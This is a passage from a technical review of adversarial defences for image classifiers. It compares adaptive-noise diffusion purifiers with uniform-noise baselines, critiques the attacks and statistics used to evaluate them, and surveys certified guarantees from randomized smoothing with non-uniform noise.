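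Even the exact gradient does not always produce the best attack. When Lee and Kim purified each image three or five times in a row, attacks that modelled only two or three rounds succeeded more often than attacks that modelled every round. For their own purifier, they tried several surrogate processes and reported the lowest accuracy, which is a stricter test than evaluating an adaptive scheme with only one surrogate.

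### The schemes beside their baselines

The next table compares each adaptive scheme with uniform noise under PGD with EOT. In each pair of figures, the uniform result comes first. The budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 4/255 on ImageNet, though the ImageNet budget for Divide and Conquer is in doubt, as discussed below.

| Scheme and uniform baseline | Dataset | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
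|---|---|---|---|
| Divide and Conquer, DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 90.1 → 93.2 | 46.8 → 59.4 |
| Divide and Conquer, Lee and Kim's purifier | CIFAR-10 | 90.2 → 93.2 | 55.8 → 59.4 |
| Divide and Conquer, best of three DiffPure levels | ImageNet | 72.9 → 74.5 | 48.2 → 60.1 |
| Divide and Conquer, best of three DiffPure levels | SVHN | 85.7 → 90.0 | 45.1 → 62.5 |
| SSNI, DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 89.7 → 93.3 | 48.0 → 48.6 |
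| SSNI, Lee and Kim's purifier | CIFAR-10 | 90.1 → 93.6 | 56.1 → 56.5 |
| SSNI, DiffPure | ImageNet | 68.2 → 70.3 | 30.3 → 33.7 |
| SSNI, GDMP | ImageNet | 74.2 → 75.1 | 0.4 → 5.2 |
| MANI, DiffPure | CIFAR-10, CLIP classifier | 86.5 → 87.7 | 85.6 → 86.8 |
| MANI, FreqPure | CIFAR-10, CLIP classifier | 91.8 → 94.1 | 90.2 → 91.0 |

The adaptive scheme does better than uniform noise on both measures in every row. Some rows are less reliable than others, though, and the highest robust accuracies, those with MANI, come from the weakest test.

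### Divide and Conquer against uniform noise

The first row differs from the published comparison, in which Pei and colleagues give DiffPure a robust accuracy of 56.84%, only 2.5 points below their own method. That figure is almost certainly a misprint for the 46.84% that Lee and Kim measured. The other two accuracies in the row match Lee and Kim's exactly, and the spread of 0.59 beside the doubtful figure belongs to the next row. Pei and colleagues also claim a lead of 3.56 points over the best rival, which is their margin over Lee and Kim's purifier at 55.82%. If DiffPure had reached 56.84%, it would have been the best rival. *MANI-Pure* repeats the 56.84% figure, but *NADD* gives 46.84%.

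Correcting the misprint widens Divide and Conquer's lead over DiffPure to 12.5 points, but uniform noise can achieve much of this gain. Lee and Kim's purifier adds equally strong noise to every pixel, and its robust accuracy is nine points above DiffPure's. It adds and removes noise eight times, with 30 forward steps in each of the first four rounds, 50 in each of the next two and 125 in each of the last two. *NADD*, which also treats all pixels alike, reaches 59.5% robust accuracy, level with Divide and Conquer. Its standard accuracy is 90.2%, about three points below Divide and Conquer's.

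The diffusion model may account for some of the rest. On CIFAR-10, Divide and Conquer and *NADD* both used EDM, a newer model than the one Lee and Kim used to test DiffPure and their own purifier. The two schemes are quite different, but they scored within 0.2 points of each other, and both beat the methods that used the older model. Testing DiffPure with EDM would be easy and would help show how much the diffusion model matters.

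This explanation does not work for the other datasets. On ImageNet, Pei and colleagues used a guided-diffusion model, as Lee and Kim had, and on SVHN they trained one with the same architecture and settings. These are also the datasets where the scheme leads by most. Pei and colleagues ran DiffPure at three noise levels on both, which allows a rough comparison at equal standard accuracy:

| Defence | ImageNet standard (%) | ImageNet robust (%) | SVHN standard (%) | SVHN robust (%) |
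|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, $t^*=0.2$ | 74.0 | 40.6 | 92.6 | 35.5 |
| DiffPure, $t^*=0.3$ | 72.9 | 48.2 | 85.7 | 45.1 |
| DiffPure, $t^*=0.4$ | 61.7 | 41.7 | 73.6 | 43.6 |
| Divide and Conquer | 74.5 | 60.1 | 90.0 | 62.5 |

On SVHN, linear interpolation between the first two noise levels gives uniform noise a robust accuracy of about 39% at a standard accuracy of 90.0%. Divide and Conquer's robust accuracy is 23 points higher. On ImageNet, Divide and Conquer has slightly higher standard accuracy than the weakest uniform noise, and its robust accuracy is 19 points higher. Better tuning of a single noise level could not plausibly close gaps this large. They are the best evidence in this group of papers that something in an adaptive scheme works.

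The caption of the ImageNet comparison gives a budget of 8/255, which is probably wrong. The adversarially trained networks in the same table have exactly the accuracies that Lee and Kim published for 4/255. Pei and colleagues also give Lee and Kim's purifier 46.6% robust accuracy, above the 42.2% that Lee and Kim reported, and doubling the budget should have lowered it. If the new scheme did face 8/255, its lead would be larger than it looks.

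The remaining doubt is whether the attack was as strong against adaptive noise as against the uniform baselines. Pei and colleagues used 200 PGD steps on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet, with 20 draws per step and a surrogate process for the denoising. Those settings follow Lee and Kim's recommendations and are adequate for DiffPure, which has no mask. But the paper describes no gradient through the thresholded mask, so the attacker probably could not deliberately change it. The attack on the uniform baselines does not have this limitation, so part of the 12 to 23 point advantage could come from a weaker attack on adaptive noise. Measuring how much would require an attack that uses a smooth approximation of the mask.

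### Why AutoAttack's 80% does not count

Under AutoAttack, Divide and Conquer kept 80.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 10 points more than Lee and Kim's purifier, and 84.8% with a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16. PGD reduced accuracy to 59.4% with the first classifier and 59.8% with the larger one. The scheme's robustness is therefore no higher than the PGD figures, and the AutoAttack figures show only that AutoAttack was the weaker attack against it.

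AutoAttack normally does better than PGD. In the same comparison, it reduced the accuracy of the three adversarially trained networks by 2.5 to 4 points more than PGD did. Against purifiers, PGD did better, by 12 points for *NADD*, 15 for Lee and Kim's purifier, 17 for DiffPure and 21 for Divide and Conquer. AutoAttack's versions of PGD set their step size by checking whether the loss is still rising, and random noise in the loss could make that check unreliable. The thresholded mask need not be the cause, because Pei and colleagues also list two purifiers without a mask, and the gaps for those are even wider, at 26 and 28 points.

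Divide and Conquer also does worse than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when each defence is judged by the lower of its two results. The three adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 networks all kept at least 61% accuracy under both attacks, while Divide and Conquer kept 59.4%. With the larger classifier, the adversarially trained networks kept about 66% and Divide and Conquer 59.8%. Its claim to outperform adversarial training in this setting is based on its AutoAttack results. Its standard accuracy is higher, at 93.2% compared with 87.5% to 88.6% for the smaller networks. Under the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, its robust accuracy is also higher, at 87.1% compared with 78.8% for the best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 under the attack that reduced that network's accuracy more.

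Adding uniform purification to an adversarially trained network made it less robust. The network kept 69.0% accuracy under PGD by itself. When Lee and Kim placed a purifier in front of it, accuracy fell to 58.2% with 100 forward steps and to 53.0% with 200.

The ranking changes again under BPDA, where Lee and Kim's purifier, which uses uniform noise, kept 88.4% and Divide and Conquer, which uses adaptive noise, kept 86.7%. This is weak evidence for uniform noise because both schemes lost about 30 further points under PGD, so neither BPDA figure is close to the scheme's true robustness. The AutoAttack figures are weak evidence for adaptive noise for the same reason.

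### SSNI against uniform noise

Sun and colleagues made cleaner comparisons by running three uniform purifiers with and without SSNI, using the same diffusion model, sampler, classifier and attack settings. SSNI raised standard accuracy every time, by 0.85 to 4.43 points. Robust accuracy under PGD with EOT changed by −0.39 to +4.82 points over fifteen comparisons, with a median gain of 0.40. Three of the four largest gains were with GDMP, whose robust accuracy was already low. On ImageNet it rose from 0.39% to 5.21%, which is still almost no protection.

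The results are similar when we take the lowest accuracy over all the attacks. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, SSNI raised this figure from 47.2% to 48.2% for DiffPure, from 36.7% to 41.0% for GDMP and from 56.0% to 56.5% for Lee and Kim's purifier. SSNI therefore mainly improves standard accuracy and leaves robust accuracy about the same.

That is still an improvement, because uniform noise usually loses robustness when it gains accuracy. On SVHN, lowering DiffPure's stopping time from 0.3 to 0.2 raised standard accuracy by seven points but cut robust accuracy by almost ten. However, uniform noise can also gain standard accuracy without losing robustness, as SSNI does, if the classifier's outputs are averaged over several purified copies. Lee and Kim found that averaging over 40 copies raised standard accuracy by 8.2 points at 200 forward steps, while robust accuracy stayed level. Their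 own purifier already averages ten copies. If Sun and colleagues kept that setting, the 3.45 points that SSNI added to it came on top of most of the benefit of averaging.

Differences between laboratories are larger than SSNI's effect. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues measured a standard accuracy of 68.2% and a robust accuracy of 30.3% for DiffPure, while Lee and Kim measured 71.5% and 38.7% with the same type of classifier and the same budget. Adding SSNI raised Sun and colleagues' figures to 70.3% and 33.7%, which are still below Lee and Kim's for plain DiffPure. A comparison within one laboratory is therefore much more informative than one that takes its baseline from another paper, as most of the CIFAR-10 comparisons for Divide and Conquer do.

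As with the mask in Divide and Conquer, the attack did not fully exploit the adaptive part of the defence, because it did not try to keep the score norm low. An attack that did would need to cause only a small loss to cancel the median gain of 0.40 points.

### MANI and an attack that barely works

With the CLIP classifier, MANI raised accuracy under PGD by 0.85 to 1.76 points for the four purifiers tested, but the baselines cast doubt on these gains. DiffPure's accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 85.6% under attack, whereas Lee and Kim measured a drop from 90.1% to 46.8% with another classifier. Either CLIP makes purification far more robust or the attack failed.

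The results in *MANI-Pure* itself suggest that the attack failed. Its appendix tests the full method, MANI with FreqPure, on WideResNet-28-10 under what it describes as the same settings. Accuracy drops from 92.6% to 61.3% there, but only from 94.1% to 91.0% with CLIP. Both classifiers are almost defenceless without purification, so CLIP is not robust by itself.

BPDA lowered DiffPure's accuracy with CLIP to 85.0%, about the same as PGD did. In Lee and Kim's tests, the two attacks were almost 35 points apart because PGD used the purifier's real gradients and BPDA did not. The similar results with CLIP would be expected if PGD had not used the real gradients there either. The paper reporting the CLIP results does not describe how it computed PGD's gradients.

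The attack was also short, with 10 steps and 10 draws, compared with Lee and Kim's 200 steps and 20 draws. *MANI-Pure* justifies this with a plot of accuracy against the number of steps, in which undefended networks quickly fall towards zero and purified ones hardly change. A robust defence would produce such a flat line, but so would an attack with useless gradients.

For the $\ell_2$ budget, 10 steps of PGD were too few even against the undefended CLIP classifier, which kept 55.9% accuracy under PGD but fell to zero under AutoAttack. The appendix gives a step size of 0.007 for all attacks unless otherwise stated. If that is the Euclidean length of each step, 10 steps can move an image at most 0.07 from its starting point, or 14% of the budget of 0.5. The $\ell_2$ gains reported for MANI would then have been measured against a much weaker attack than the stated budget suggests.

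The evaluation used the standard version of AutoAttack, which is meant for deterministic defences. The claim that the method has the highest robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard depends on this evaluation, so it compares a randomised defence tested with an unsuitable attack to deterministic networks tested with a suitable one.

The WideResNet results are more believable, but they do not separate MANI's effect from that of uniform noise, because both entries include FreqPure. Adding MANI raised accuracy under PGD from 59.4% to 61.3%. On ResNet-50, it raised accuracy by 0.3 points under PGD and lowered it by 1.7 under AutoAttack. The WideResNet table also lists Lee and Kim's published 55.8%, which used 200 steps. If the new result used only 10, as the stated settings imply, the 5.5-point lead over their purifier has no clear meaning.

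### What 512 images can show

These evaluations used 512 attacked images per dataset, except for the ImageNet tests in *MANI-Pure*, which used 1,000. The standard error is about two points for a single result and about 3.1 points for the difference between two defences tested on separate samples. Divide and Conquer's lead of 12.5 points over DiffPure on CIFAR-10 is therefore four standard errors, and its leads over the best uniform level on ImageNet and SVHN are also well beyond what chance would explain. Its lead of 3.6 points over Lee and Kim's purifier is only slightly more than one standard error.

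The "±" beside many of the published accuracies is the standard deviation over repeated runs, usually three, on a fixed set of images. It reflects the randomness of the noise and the attack, but not the error from choosing a particular set of images. A result with a small "±" could still change by several points on another 512 photographs.

Testing both defences on the same images reduces the error in the comparison, and the reduction is larger when they disagree less often. MANI raised the accuracy of one purifier, DDPM++, from 84.77% to 86.33% under PGD, a gain of eight images. If MANI corrected eight errors and introduced none, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If it corrected 40 and introduced 32, the standard error would be 1.7 percentage points, and chance could easily explain the gain of 1.6. The published totals would be the same in both cases. A list of which images each defence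 got right would take no extra work to produce, and would settle the question if repeated runs gave similar lists.

A larger test is also feasible. If two defences disagree on a tenth of the images, a test on 512 images has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.9 points at the 5% significance level. Detecting a two-point difference with the same reliability takes about 2,000 images. Purifiers are random, so they may disagree more often, which would require an even larger test.

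Tuning biases a defence's measured robustness upward. Pei and colleagues chose the threshold and the two noise levels by robust accuracy, and Sun and colleagues chose the sharpness of their sigmoid rule in the same way. Neither paper's main text mentions using separate images for tuning. If ten settings were equally good and each result varied with a standard deviation of 1.25 points, the best of the ten would look about two points better than it was. Lee and Kim also searched widely for the best settings of their multi-step purifier, so that baseline may have the same advantage. DiffPure does not, because its usual 100 forward steps on CIFAR-10 were tuned against the older, weaker attack. With five denoising steps, Lee and Kim measured 44.8% robust accuracy at 100 forward steps and 50.4% at 200, though standard accuracy was somewhat lower at 200.

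### Controls that would separate placement from everything else

Besides its mask, Divide and Conquer differs from DiffPure in its noise levels, sampler, averaging and repeated return to the received image, and on CIFAR-10 it also uses a different diffusion model. Any of these other differences could change robust accuracy by several points. Lee and Kim compared two samplers, DDPM, which adds fresh noise at every denoising step, and DDIM, which can take longer steps and need not add any. With 100 forward steps of uniform noise, robust accuracy was 7.6 points higher with DDPM. Sun and colleagues compared the same samplers, also with 100 forward steps of uniform noise, and found DDPM 10.5 points higher.

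Three additional versions of Divide and Conquer would isolate the mask, provided that each kept the same diffusion model, sampler and averaging:

| Version | What a tie with the real mask would mean |
|---|---|
| Random mask of equal area | Two noise levels help, but their location does not matter |
| Inverted mask, covering equally many of the least active pixels | The classifier's activations are a poor guide to location |
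| Uniform noise, tuned to the same standard accuracy | Uneven noise has no advantage |

The random mask should have connected patches like the real one. The denoiser could restore scattered single pixels from their neighbours much more easily, so the comparison would depend on shape as well as location. If the inverted mask did better than the real one, the result would support the idea behind Pixel Deflection, which failed against an informed attacker but used only a simple denoiser.

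Pei and colleagues report none of these versions. Their DiffPure results at several noise levels come closest to the third, but use a different sampler. Each version also needs its own attack. Images computed against the real mask are not optimised against the other masks, so reusing them would favour those masks.

For SSNI, the corresponding control is to shuffle the noise levels, so that each image gets the level computed for another. Shuffling only among attacked images would test whether matching the level to the image matters. Shuffling among clean and attacked images together would test whether SSNI benefits from treating the two groups differently, which is its stated purpose. Both shuffles keep the total amount of noise the same. MANI should be tested against the rescaled and shuffled noise map described earlier, using an attack strong enough to reduce DiffPure's accuracy at least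 to the figure that Lee and Kim measured.

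## Provable guarantees with non-uniform noise

The robust accuracies in the previous section were measured against specific attacks, so a better attack could lower them. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, guarantees an accuracy that holds against any attack. The standard proof assumes uniform noise. Some kinds of adaptive noise keep the guarantee and others break it, depending mainly on whether the attacker can influence the noise.

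### The radius for uniform noise

Suppose the classifier gives the majority label to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies and the runner-up to a share $p_B$. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ at every pixel, the majority label stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R=0.64$. If the vote were 99% to 1%, the radius would be 1.16.

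Of all the classifiers that could have produced the observed vote, the proof uses the one most favourable to the attacker. With two classes, this classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. A perturbation of length $\|\delta\|$ then reduces the majority's share to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/\sigma)$. In the first example, a perturbation of length 0.5 reduces the share from 90% to 61%, and a length of 0.64 reduces it to 50%.

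The bound therefore needs no information about the network or the image beyond the vote, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also points out. It is also tight, meaning that the vote alone cannot justify a larger radius. A particular network may still be much more robust than its certificate, because that network is unlikely to be the worst case.

In practice the defender has to estimate $p_A$ from a finite number of copies. With 100,000 copies and a permitted failure probability of 0.001, even a unanimous vote proves only that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, which caps the radius at $3.81\sigma$. Large radii therefore require strong noise, which lowers standard accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues had 67% standard accuracy with $\sigma=0.25$ and could certify 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. With $\sigma=1$, standard accuracy was 44%, and they could certify 12% at a radius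 of 3. (Certified accuracy counts only images that get the correct label and a radius at least as large as the one stated.)

The theorem also covers diffusion purification with uniform noise, because the classifier it applies to can include a denoiser and can itself be random. Dividing DiffPure's noisy image by $\sqrt{a_t}$ gives the received image plus Gaussian noise of strength $\sqrt{(1-a_t)/a_t}$. After 100 steps this strength is 0.33 on the pixel scale from −1 to 1, or 0.17 on the scale from 0 to 1. If many purified copies were classified and the vote split 90% to 10%, the certified radius would be about 0.21 on the 0 to 1 scale. DiffPure normally classifies a single purified copy, so its published accuracies have no such guarantee.

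### A fixed noise map

Now let the noise have a different strength $\sigma_i$ at each pixel, with the same map for every image. If we divide each pixel value by its own $\sigma_i$, the noise becomes uniform again and the original theorem applies to the rescaled image. Scaling back gives the condition

$$\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{\delta_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}<\tfrac12\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

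The safe region is an ellipsoid, longer in the directions with more noise. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) derived this result in *ANCER* by bounding how fast the vote can shift as the image changes.

An $\ell_2$ attacker will choose the shortest axis of the ellipsoid, so the guaranteed $\ell_2$ radius depends on the smallest $\sigma_i$. Suppose half the pixels have $\sigma_i=0.25$, the other half have $\sigma_i=1$, and the vote is again 90% to 10%. The region extends 1.28 along a pixel with $\sigma_i=1$ but 0.32 along one with $\sigma_i=0.25$, so the radius is 0.32. Uniform noise with the same average variance has $\sigma=0.73$ and would give a radius of 0.93 for the same vote. To match that radius, the non-uniform noise would have to raise $p_A$ from 0.9 to about 0.9999.

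Uneven noise weakens the guarantee less against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, who has to spread the perturbation over all the pixels to use the full budget. Setting $\delta_i=\pm\epsilon$ in the condition shows that the map above gives the same guarantee as uniform noise of 0.34, which is better than 0.25 but still below 0.73. In both cases, uneven noise can give a stronger guarantee than uniform noise only by making the noisy images easier to classify.

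Papers on ellipsoids often also report the ellipsoid's volume. Eiras and colleagues define a "proxy radius", which replaces the smallest $\sigma_i$ with the geometric mean of all the $\sigma_i$. In the example it is 0.64, twice the guaranteed radius. A larger volume means that more perturbations are harmless, but an attacker needs only one harmful perturbation to succeed.

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) proposes two kinds of fixed map for its method, UCAN. One follows a preset pattern with the least noise at the centre of the image, where the object usually is. The other comes from a small network that learns one map for the whole dataset. Both keep the ellipsoid guarantee. The abstract claims gains of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii, but this is relative and could mean an increase from 5% to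 14%. The paper uses both the guaranteed radius and the volume measure, and describes the volume measure as an auxiliary metric rather than a formal guarantee.

### Noise chosen for each image

The best $\sigma$ varies from image to image. An image far from the decision boundary can tolerate strong noise and get a large radius, while the same noise might change the label of an image near the boundary. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses gradient steps on the formula for $R$ to search for the $\sigma$ that gives each image the largest radius.

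Searching for $\sigma$ separately for each image breaks the proof, because the theorem compares the votes at the clean and attacked images under the same noise, and the search may choose a different $\sigma$ for the attacked image. If it does, the clean image's radius does not guarantee the attacked image's label.

Alfarra and colleagues recognised the problem and added a memory of earlier images, with their labels and certified regions, to prevent regions with different labels from overlapping. If a new image falls inside a stored region but gets a different label, the system replaces that label with the stored one. If the image falls outside but its own region overlaps a stored one with a different label, the system shrinks the new region until they no longer overlap.

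The memory makes the answers consistent, but the outcome depends on which image comes first. If the attacked image arrives before the clean one, the memory contains nothing to correct it, so the system stores the wrong label and could later apply it to the clean image too. An attacker can therefore avoid the protection by submitting only the attacked image.

Alfarra and colleagues never found two overlapping regions with different labels, as expected for a test set of unrelated photographs, so their experiments did not test how the memory resolves such conflicts. At a radius of 0.5, choosing $\sigma$ for each image raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 40.1% to 47.8%, and to 50.4% when the network also trained this way. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 49.0%, 53.6% and 58.4%.

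*ANCER* extends the search to a separate noise level for every pixel of every image. It maximises the proxy radius while keeping the guaranteed radius at least as large as the best single level allows, and it uses the same kind of memory. The table gives certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, for networks trained by the method of Cohen and colleagues:

| Noise used for certification | CIFAR-10 (%) | ImageNet (%) |
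|---|---|---|
| Same level for all images | 51 | 56 |
| One level per image | 62 | 59 |
| One level per pixel of each image | 77 | 70 |

These gains are large, but varying the noise level across pixels may not explain all of them. On CIFAR-10 the average proxy radius was 1.77 and the average guaranteed radius 1.45, which suggests that the typical noise level was only about a fifth above the smallest one. On ImageNet the difference was about a tenth. The search for pixel levels also started from the best single level and ran for another 100 steps. Giving the single-level search the same extra steps would show how much of the gain came from varying the noise.

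The third version of UCAN also generates a map for each image, without a memory. Hong and colleagues argue that it is sound because, in the proof, the noise comes from the clean image and stays fixed for every perturbation. That proof covers a classifier that already has the clean image, but a deployed system receives only the attacked image and has to compute the map from that, as the adaptive purifiers do. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, reject the per-image variant of an earlier method by some of the same researchers for this reason.

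With one fixed $\sigma$, the defender does not need the clean image. The defender certifies the image it receives, and if the certified radius exceeds the attacker's budget, the classifier must give the clean original the same label.

### How much the noise level may vary

One could try to repair the theorem by letting $\sigma$ change slowly from one image to the next. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how slowly. Let the clean image get noise $\sigma_0$ and the attacked one weaker noise $\sigma_1$, and let $N$ be the number of pixel values. With $p_B=1-p_A$, no certificate based on the vote can cover the attacked image if

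$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}<\sqrt{1-2\sqrt{\frac{-\ln(1-p_A)}{N}}}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, $N$ is 3,072. With $p_A=0.999$, the right-hand side is 0.951, and a slightly sharper version of the result gives 0.953. If the clean image gets noise of 0.5, every image within the certified radius must get at least 0.476. For ImageNet, the ratio must be at least 0.994, so the noise could fall only from 0.5 to 0.497. These limits apply even to a perturbation of length zero, and longer perturbations require the two noise levels to be even closer.

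Random noise in many dimensions has a very predictable length. On CIFAR-10, noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has a length of about 27.7, give or take 0.35, and noise with $\sigma=0.45$ about 24.9, so the two hardly ever overlap. A classifier could therefore give one label to images at the first distance and another to images at the second, and this would not show up in the vote at the clean image. Real networks probably don't behave like this, but a guarantee based only on the vote must cover the possibility.

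SSNI's score-based noise far exceeds these limits, more than doubling under attack in the earlier invented example. SSNI therefore can't have a certificate of this kind, though that doesn't make it insecure.

Súkeník and colleagues also designed a noise rule that stays within the limits. Lyu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ certificate. It had lower standard accuracy than uniform noise, for example 59.1% compared with 63.6% at a base noise level of 0.5.

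Noise can vary with any property of the input that the attacker cannot change, and the guarantee will still hold. *AdaptDel* (2025), which certifies sequences by deleting elements at a rate that adapts to the input, notes that Gaussian noise scaled to the input's dimension still has the ordinary certificate. This is because an attacker who changes pixel values cannot change the number of pixels.

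### Noise levels that stay constant nearby

Another solution is to prove that the noise level does not change near the image. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, showed that the ordinary radius remains valid as long as $\sigma$ is constant within that radius. This doesn't contradict the limits above, because they concern pairs of images with different noise levels and the theorem never certifies such a pair.

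One method applies randomized smoothing twice. First, an estimator runs on copies of the image with a fixed noise level and chooses one of a few levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, by majority vote. The size of the majority gives a radius within which the chosen level cannot change. The classifier then votes on copies with the chosen noise level, which gives a second radius. The certified radius is the smaller of the two. For example, if the estimator uses noise of 1 and chooses 0.5 with 80% of its votes, the first radius is 0.84. If the classifier then gives 99% of its votes to one class, the second radius is 1.16, so the certified radius is 0.84.

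The table compares the method's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of uniform noise. Every column uses a diffusion model as the denoiser. The last column also fine-tunes the classifier for the chosen noise levels.

| $\ell_2$ radius | Uniform 0.25 (%) | Uniform 0.5 (%) | Uniform 1 (%) | Dual (%) | Dual, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.6 | 73.5 | 48.0 | 68.3 | 70.5 |
| 0.5 | 57.0 | 49.5 | 32.2 | 41.3 | 45.3 |
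| 1.25 | 0 | 19.5 | 14.5 | 12.7 | 17.8 |
| 1.75 | 0 | 0 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 8.8 |

The adaptive scheme is a compromise between the uniform levels. It avoids weak uniform noise's sudden drop to zero at large radii, but uniform noise of 0.5 does better at every radius below 1.75 in the table. At each of the five radii reported for ImageNet, one of the two uniform levels did better than the fine-tuned version. The 15.6% improvement in the abstract, for a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, is relative to Multiscale, an earlier adaptive method that scored 39.2%.

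Sun, Mao and Vechev also used the estimator to choose among separate classifiers, each specialised for one noise level. This improved the overall trade-off when the specialised classifiers were stronger. Certification took 22.6 seconds per image with the basic scheme and 14.1 seconds with ordinary smoothing.

### Adaptive Randomized Smoothing

Adaptive Randomized Smoothing (ARS), the method of Lyu and colleagues, adapts the defence to each image in much more detail. It uses only noisy versions of the received image, and its guarantee accounts for each use.

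The accounting comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a random output reveals about its input. Here the two inputs to tell apart are the clean and the attacked image. If an observer can hardly distinguish them from the noisy output, the label cannot depend much on which one the defence received. For two images a distance $r$ apart, a look with noise $\sigma_1$ has a privacy cost of $r/\sigma_1$. The costs of two looks combine like the sides of a right triangle:

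$$\frac{r^2}{\sigma^2}=\frac{r^2}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{r^2}{\sigma_2^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac1{\sigma^2}=\frac1{\sigma_1^2}+\frac1{\sigma_2^2}.$$

Two looks with noise $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ have the same guarantee as a single look with noise $\sigma$ when $1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2=1/\sigma^2$. Suppose the defender wants the guarantee of $\sigma=0.5$ and uses $\sigma_1=1$ for the first look. The two terms must then sum to $1/0.25=4$. The first look contributes 1, which leaves 3 for the second, so $\sigma_2=1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$.

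The second look can depend on the result of the first without weakening the guarantee. Any computation on the first noisy image also leaves the guarantee intact, because it cannot extract more information than that image contains. ARS therefore avoids the problem with masks computed directly from the attacked image. The attacker can still influence the mask, but the accounting for the first look already includes that influence.

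For each draw of the noise, the defence works as follows:

1. Add noise of strength $\sigma_1$ to the image.
2. Pass the result to a small network that gives every pixel a mask value $w_i$ between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the received image by the mask and add fresh noise, this time weaker than $\sigma_2$ if the mask removes anything.
4. Combine the two noisy images, weighting them at each pixel so that the average pixel value is right and the noise is as small as possible.
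5. Classify the combined image.

The final label is the majority over many runs of all five steps.

Masking permits weaker noise because it shrinks the perturbation an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can make. Changing each of $d$ pixel values by $\epsilon$ produces a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $\epsilon\sqrt d$, but after masking with weights $w$, the length is at most $\epsilon\|w\|_2$. The noise in the second look can shrink in the same proportion, from $\sigma_2$ to $\sigma_2\|w\|_2/\sqrt d$, without increasing the privacy loss.

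In the same example, suppose the mask keeps a quarter of the pixels. Then $\|w\|_2/\sqrt d$ is one half, and the second look needs noise of only 0.29. After combining the two looks, the noise is 0.28 at the pixels the mask kept. At the others, only the first look contributes, so the noise is 1. Uniform smoothing would need noise of 0.5 everywhere for the same guarantee. ARS therefore produces a noise map for each image, with weak noise on the object and strong noise elsewhere. Pixel Deflection used the same placement, and Divide and Conquer used the opposite.

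The saving disappears for an $\ell_2$ budget because the attacker can put the whole perturbation on the pixels that the defence keeps, as in the twenty-pixel model.

### Results for Adaptive Randomized Smoothing

Lyu and colleagues tested ARS on three datasets, dividing the privacy budget equally between the two steps, so that $\sigma_1=\sigma_2=\sqrt2\,\sigma$. For CIFAR-10, they also pasted the small photographs near the edges of larger, irrelevant backgrounds. For CelebA, the task was to decide whether a person's mouth was slightly open in a photograph that had been randomly cropped to vary the mouth's position. Each pair in the table gives the standard accuracy of uniform smoothing, then that of ARS.

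| Dataset | $\sigma=0.25$ (%) | $\sigma=0.5$ (%) | $\sigma=1$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no background | 70.6 → 72.6 | 63.6 → 64.0 | 48.0 → 49.3 |
| CIFAR-10 on 48 × 48 background | 71.6 → 75.5 | 64.3 → 66.0 | 42.5 → 47.6 |
| CIFAR-10 on 64 × 64 background | 71.6 → 77.0 | 63.0 → 69.9 | 41.3 → 50.4 |
| CIFAR-10 on 96 × 96 background | 65.3 → 78.3 | 56.6 → 69.8 | 33.8 → 56.3 |
| CelebA | 94.3 → 97.0 | 91.0 → 94.3 | 83.3 → 91.0 |
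| ImageNet | 66.5 → 65.7 | 57.2 → 57.4 | 43.6 → 44.5 |

Certified accuracy improved more on CelebA than on ImageNet. On CelebA, with $\sigma=0.5$ and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.004, it rose from 45.0% to 79.3%. On ImageNet, with the same $\sigma$ and a radius of 0.001, it rose from 48.9% to 50.5%.

The gain is larger when more of the image is irrelevant to the task. The mask can remove much of the backgrounds, and most of a face is irrelevant when the task concerns only the mouth. An ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph has little irrelevant content, and the differences there are too small to interpret because the test used only 200 images. ImageNet photographs have backgrounds, but these often help to identify the object, which may be why the gain is so small.

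The study also tests a fixed mask learned from the training images, a control that the adaptive purifiers lack. On 96 × 96 backgrounds at $\sigma=0.5$, the fixed mask scored 59.5%, compared with 56.6% for uniform noise and 69.8% for ARS. Most of the gain therefore came from adapting the mask to each image. Without backgrounds, the fixed mask scored slightly higher than ARS at the two lower noise levels. On CelebA, the fixed mask learned to keep almost every pixel because the mouth could be nearly anywhere.

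ARS roughly doubles the computation, from about 12 to 26 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the same privacy accounting might eventually cover purification. The current adaptive purifiers would need to change, because Divide and Conquer's mask and FreqPure's low-frequency magnitudes are both computed from the received image without added noise, which makes the privacy loss unbounded.

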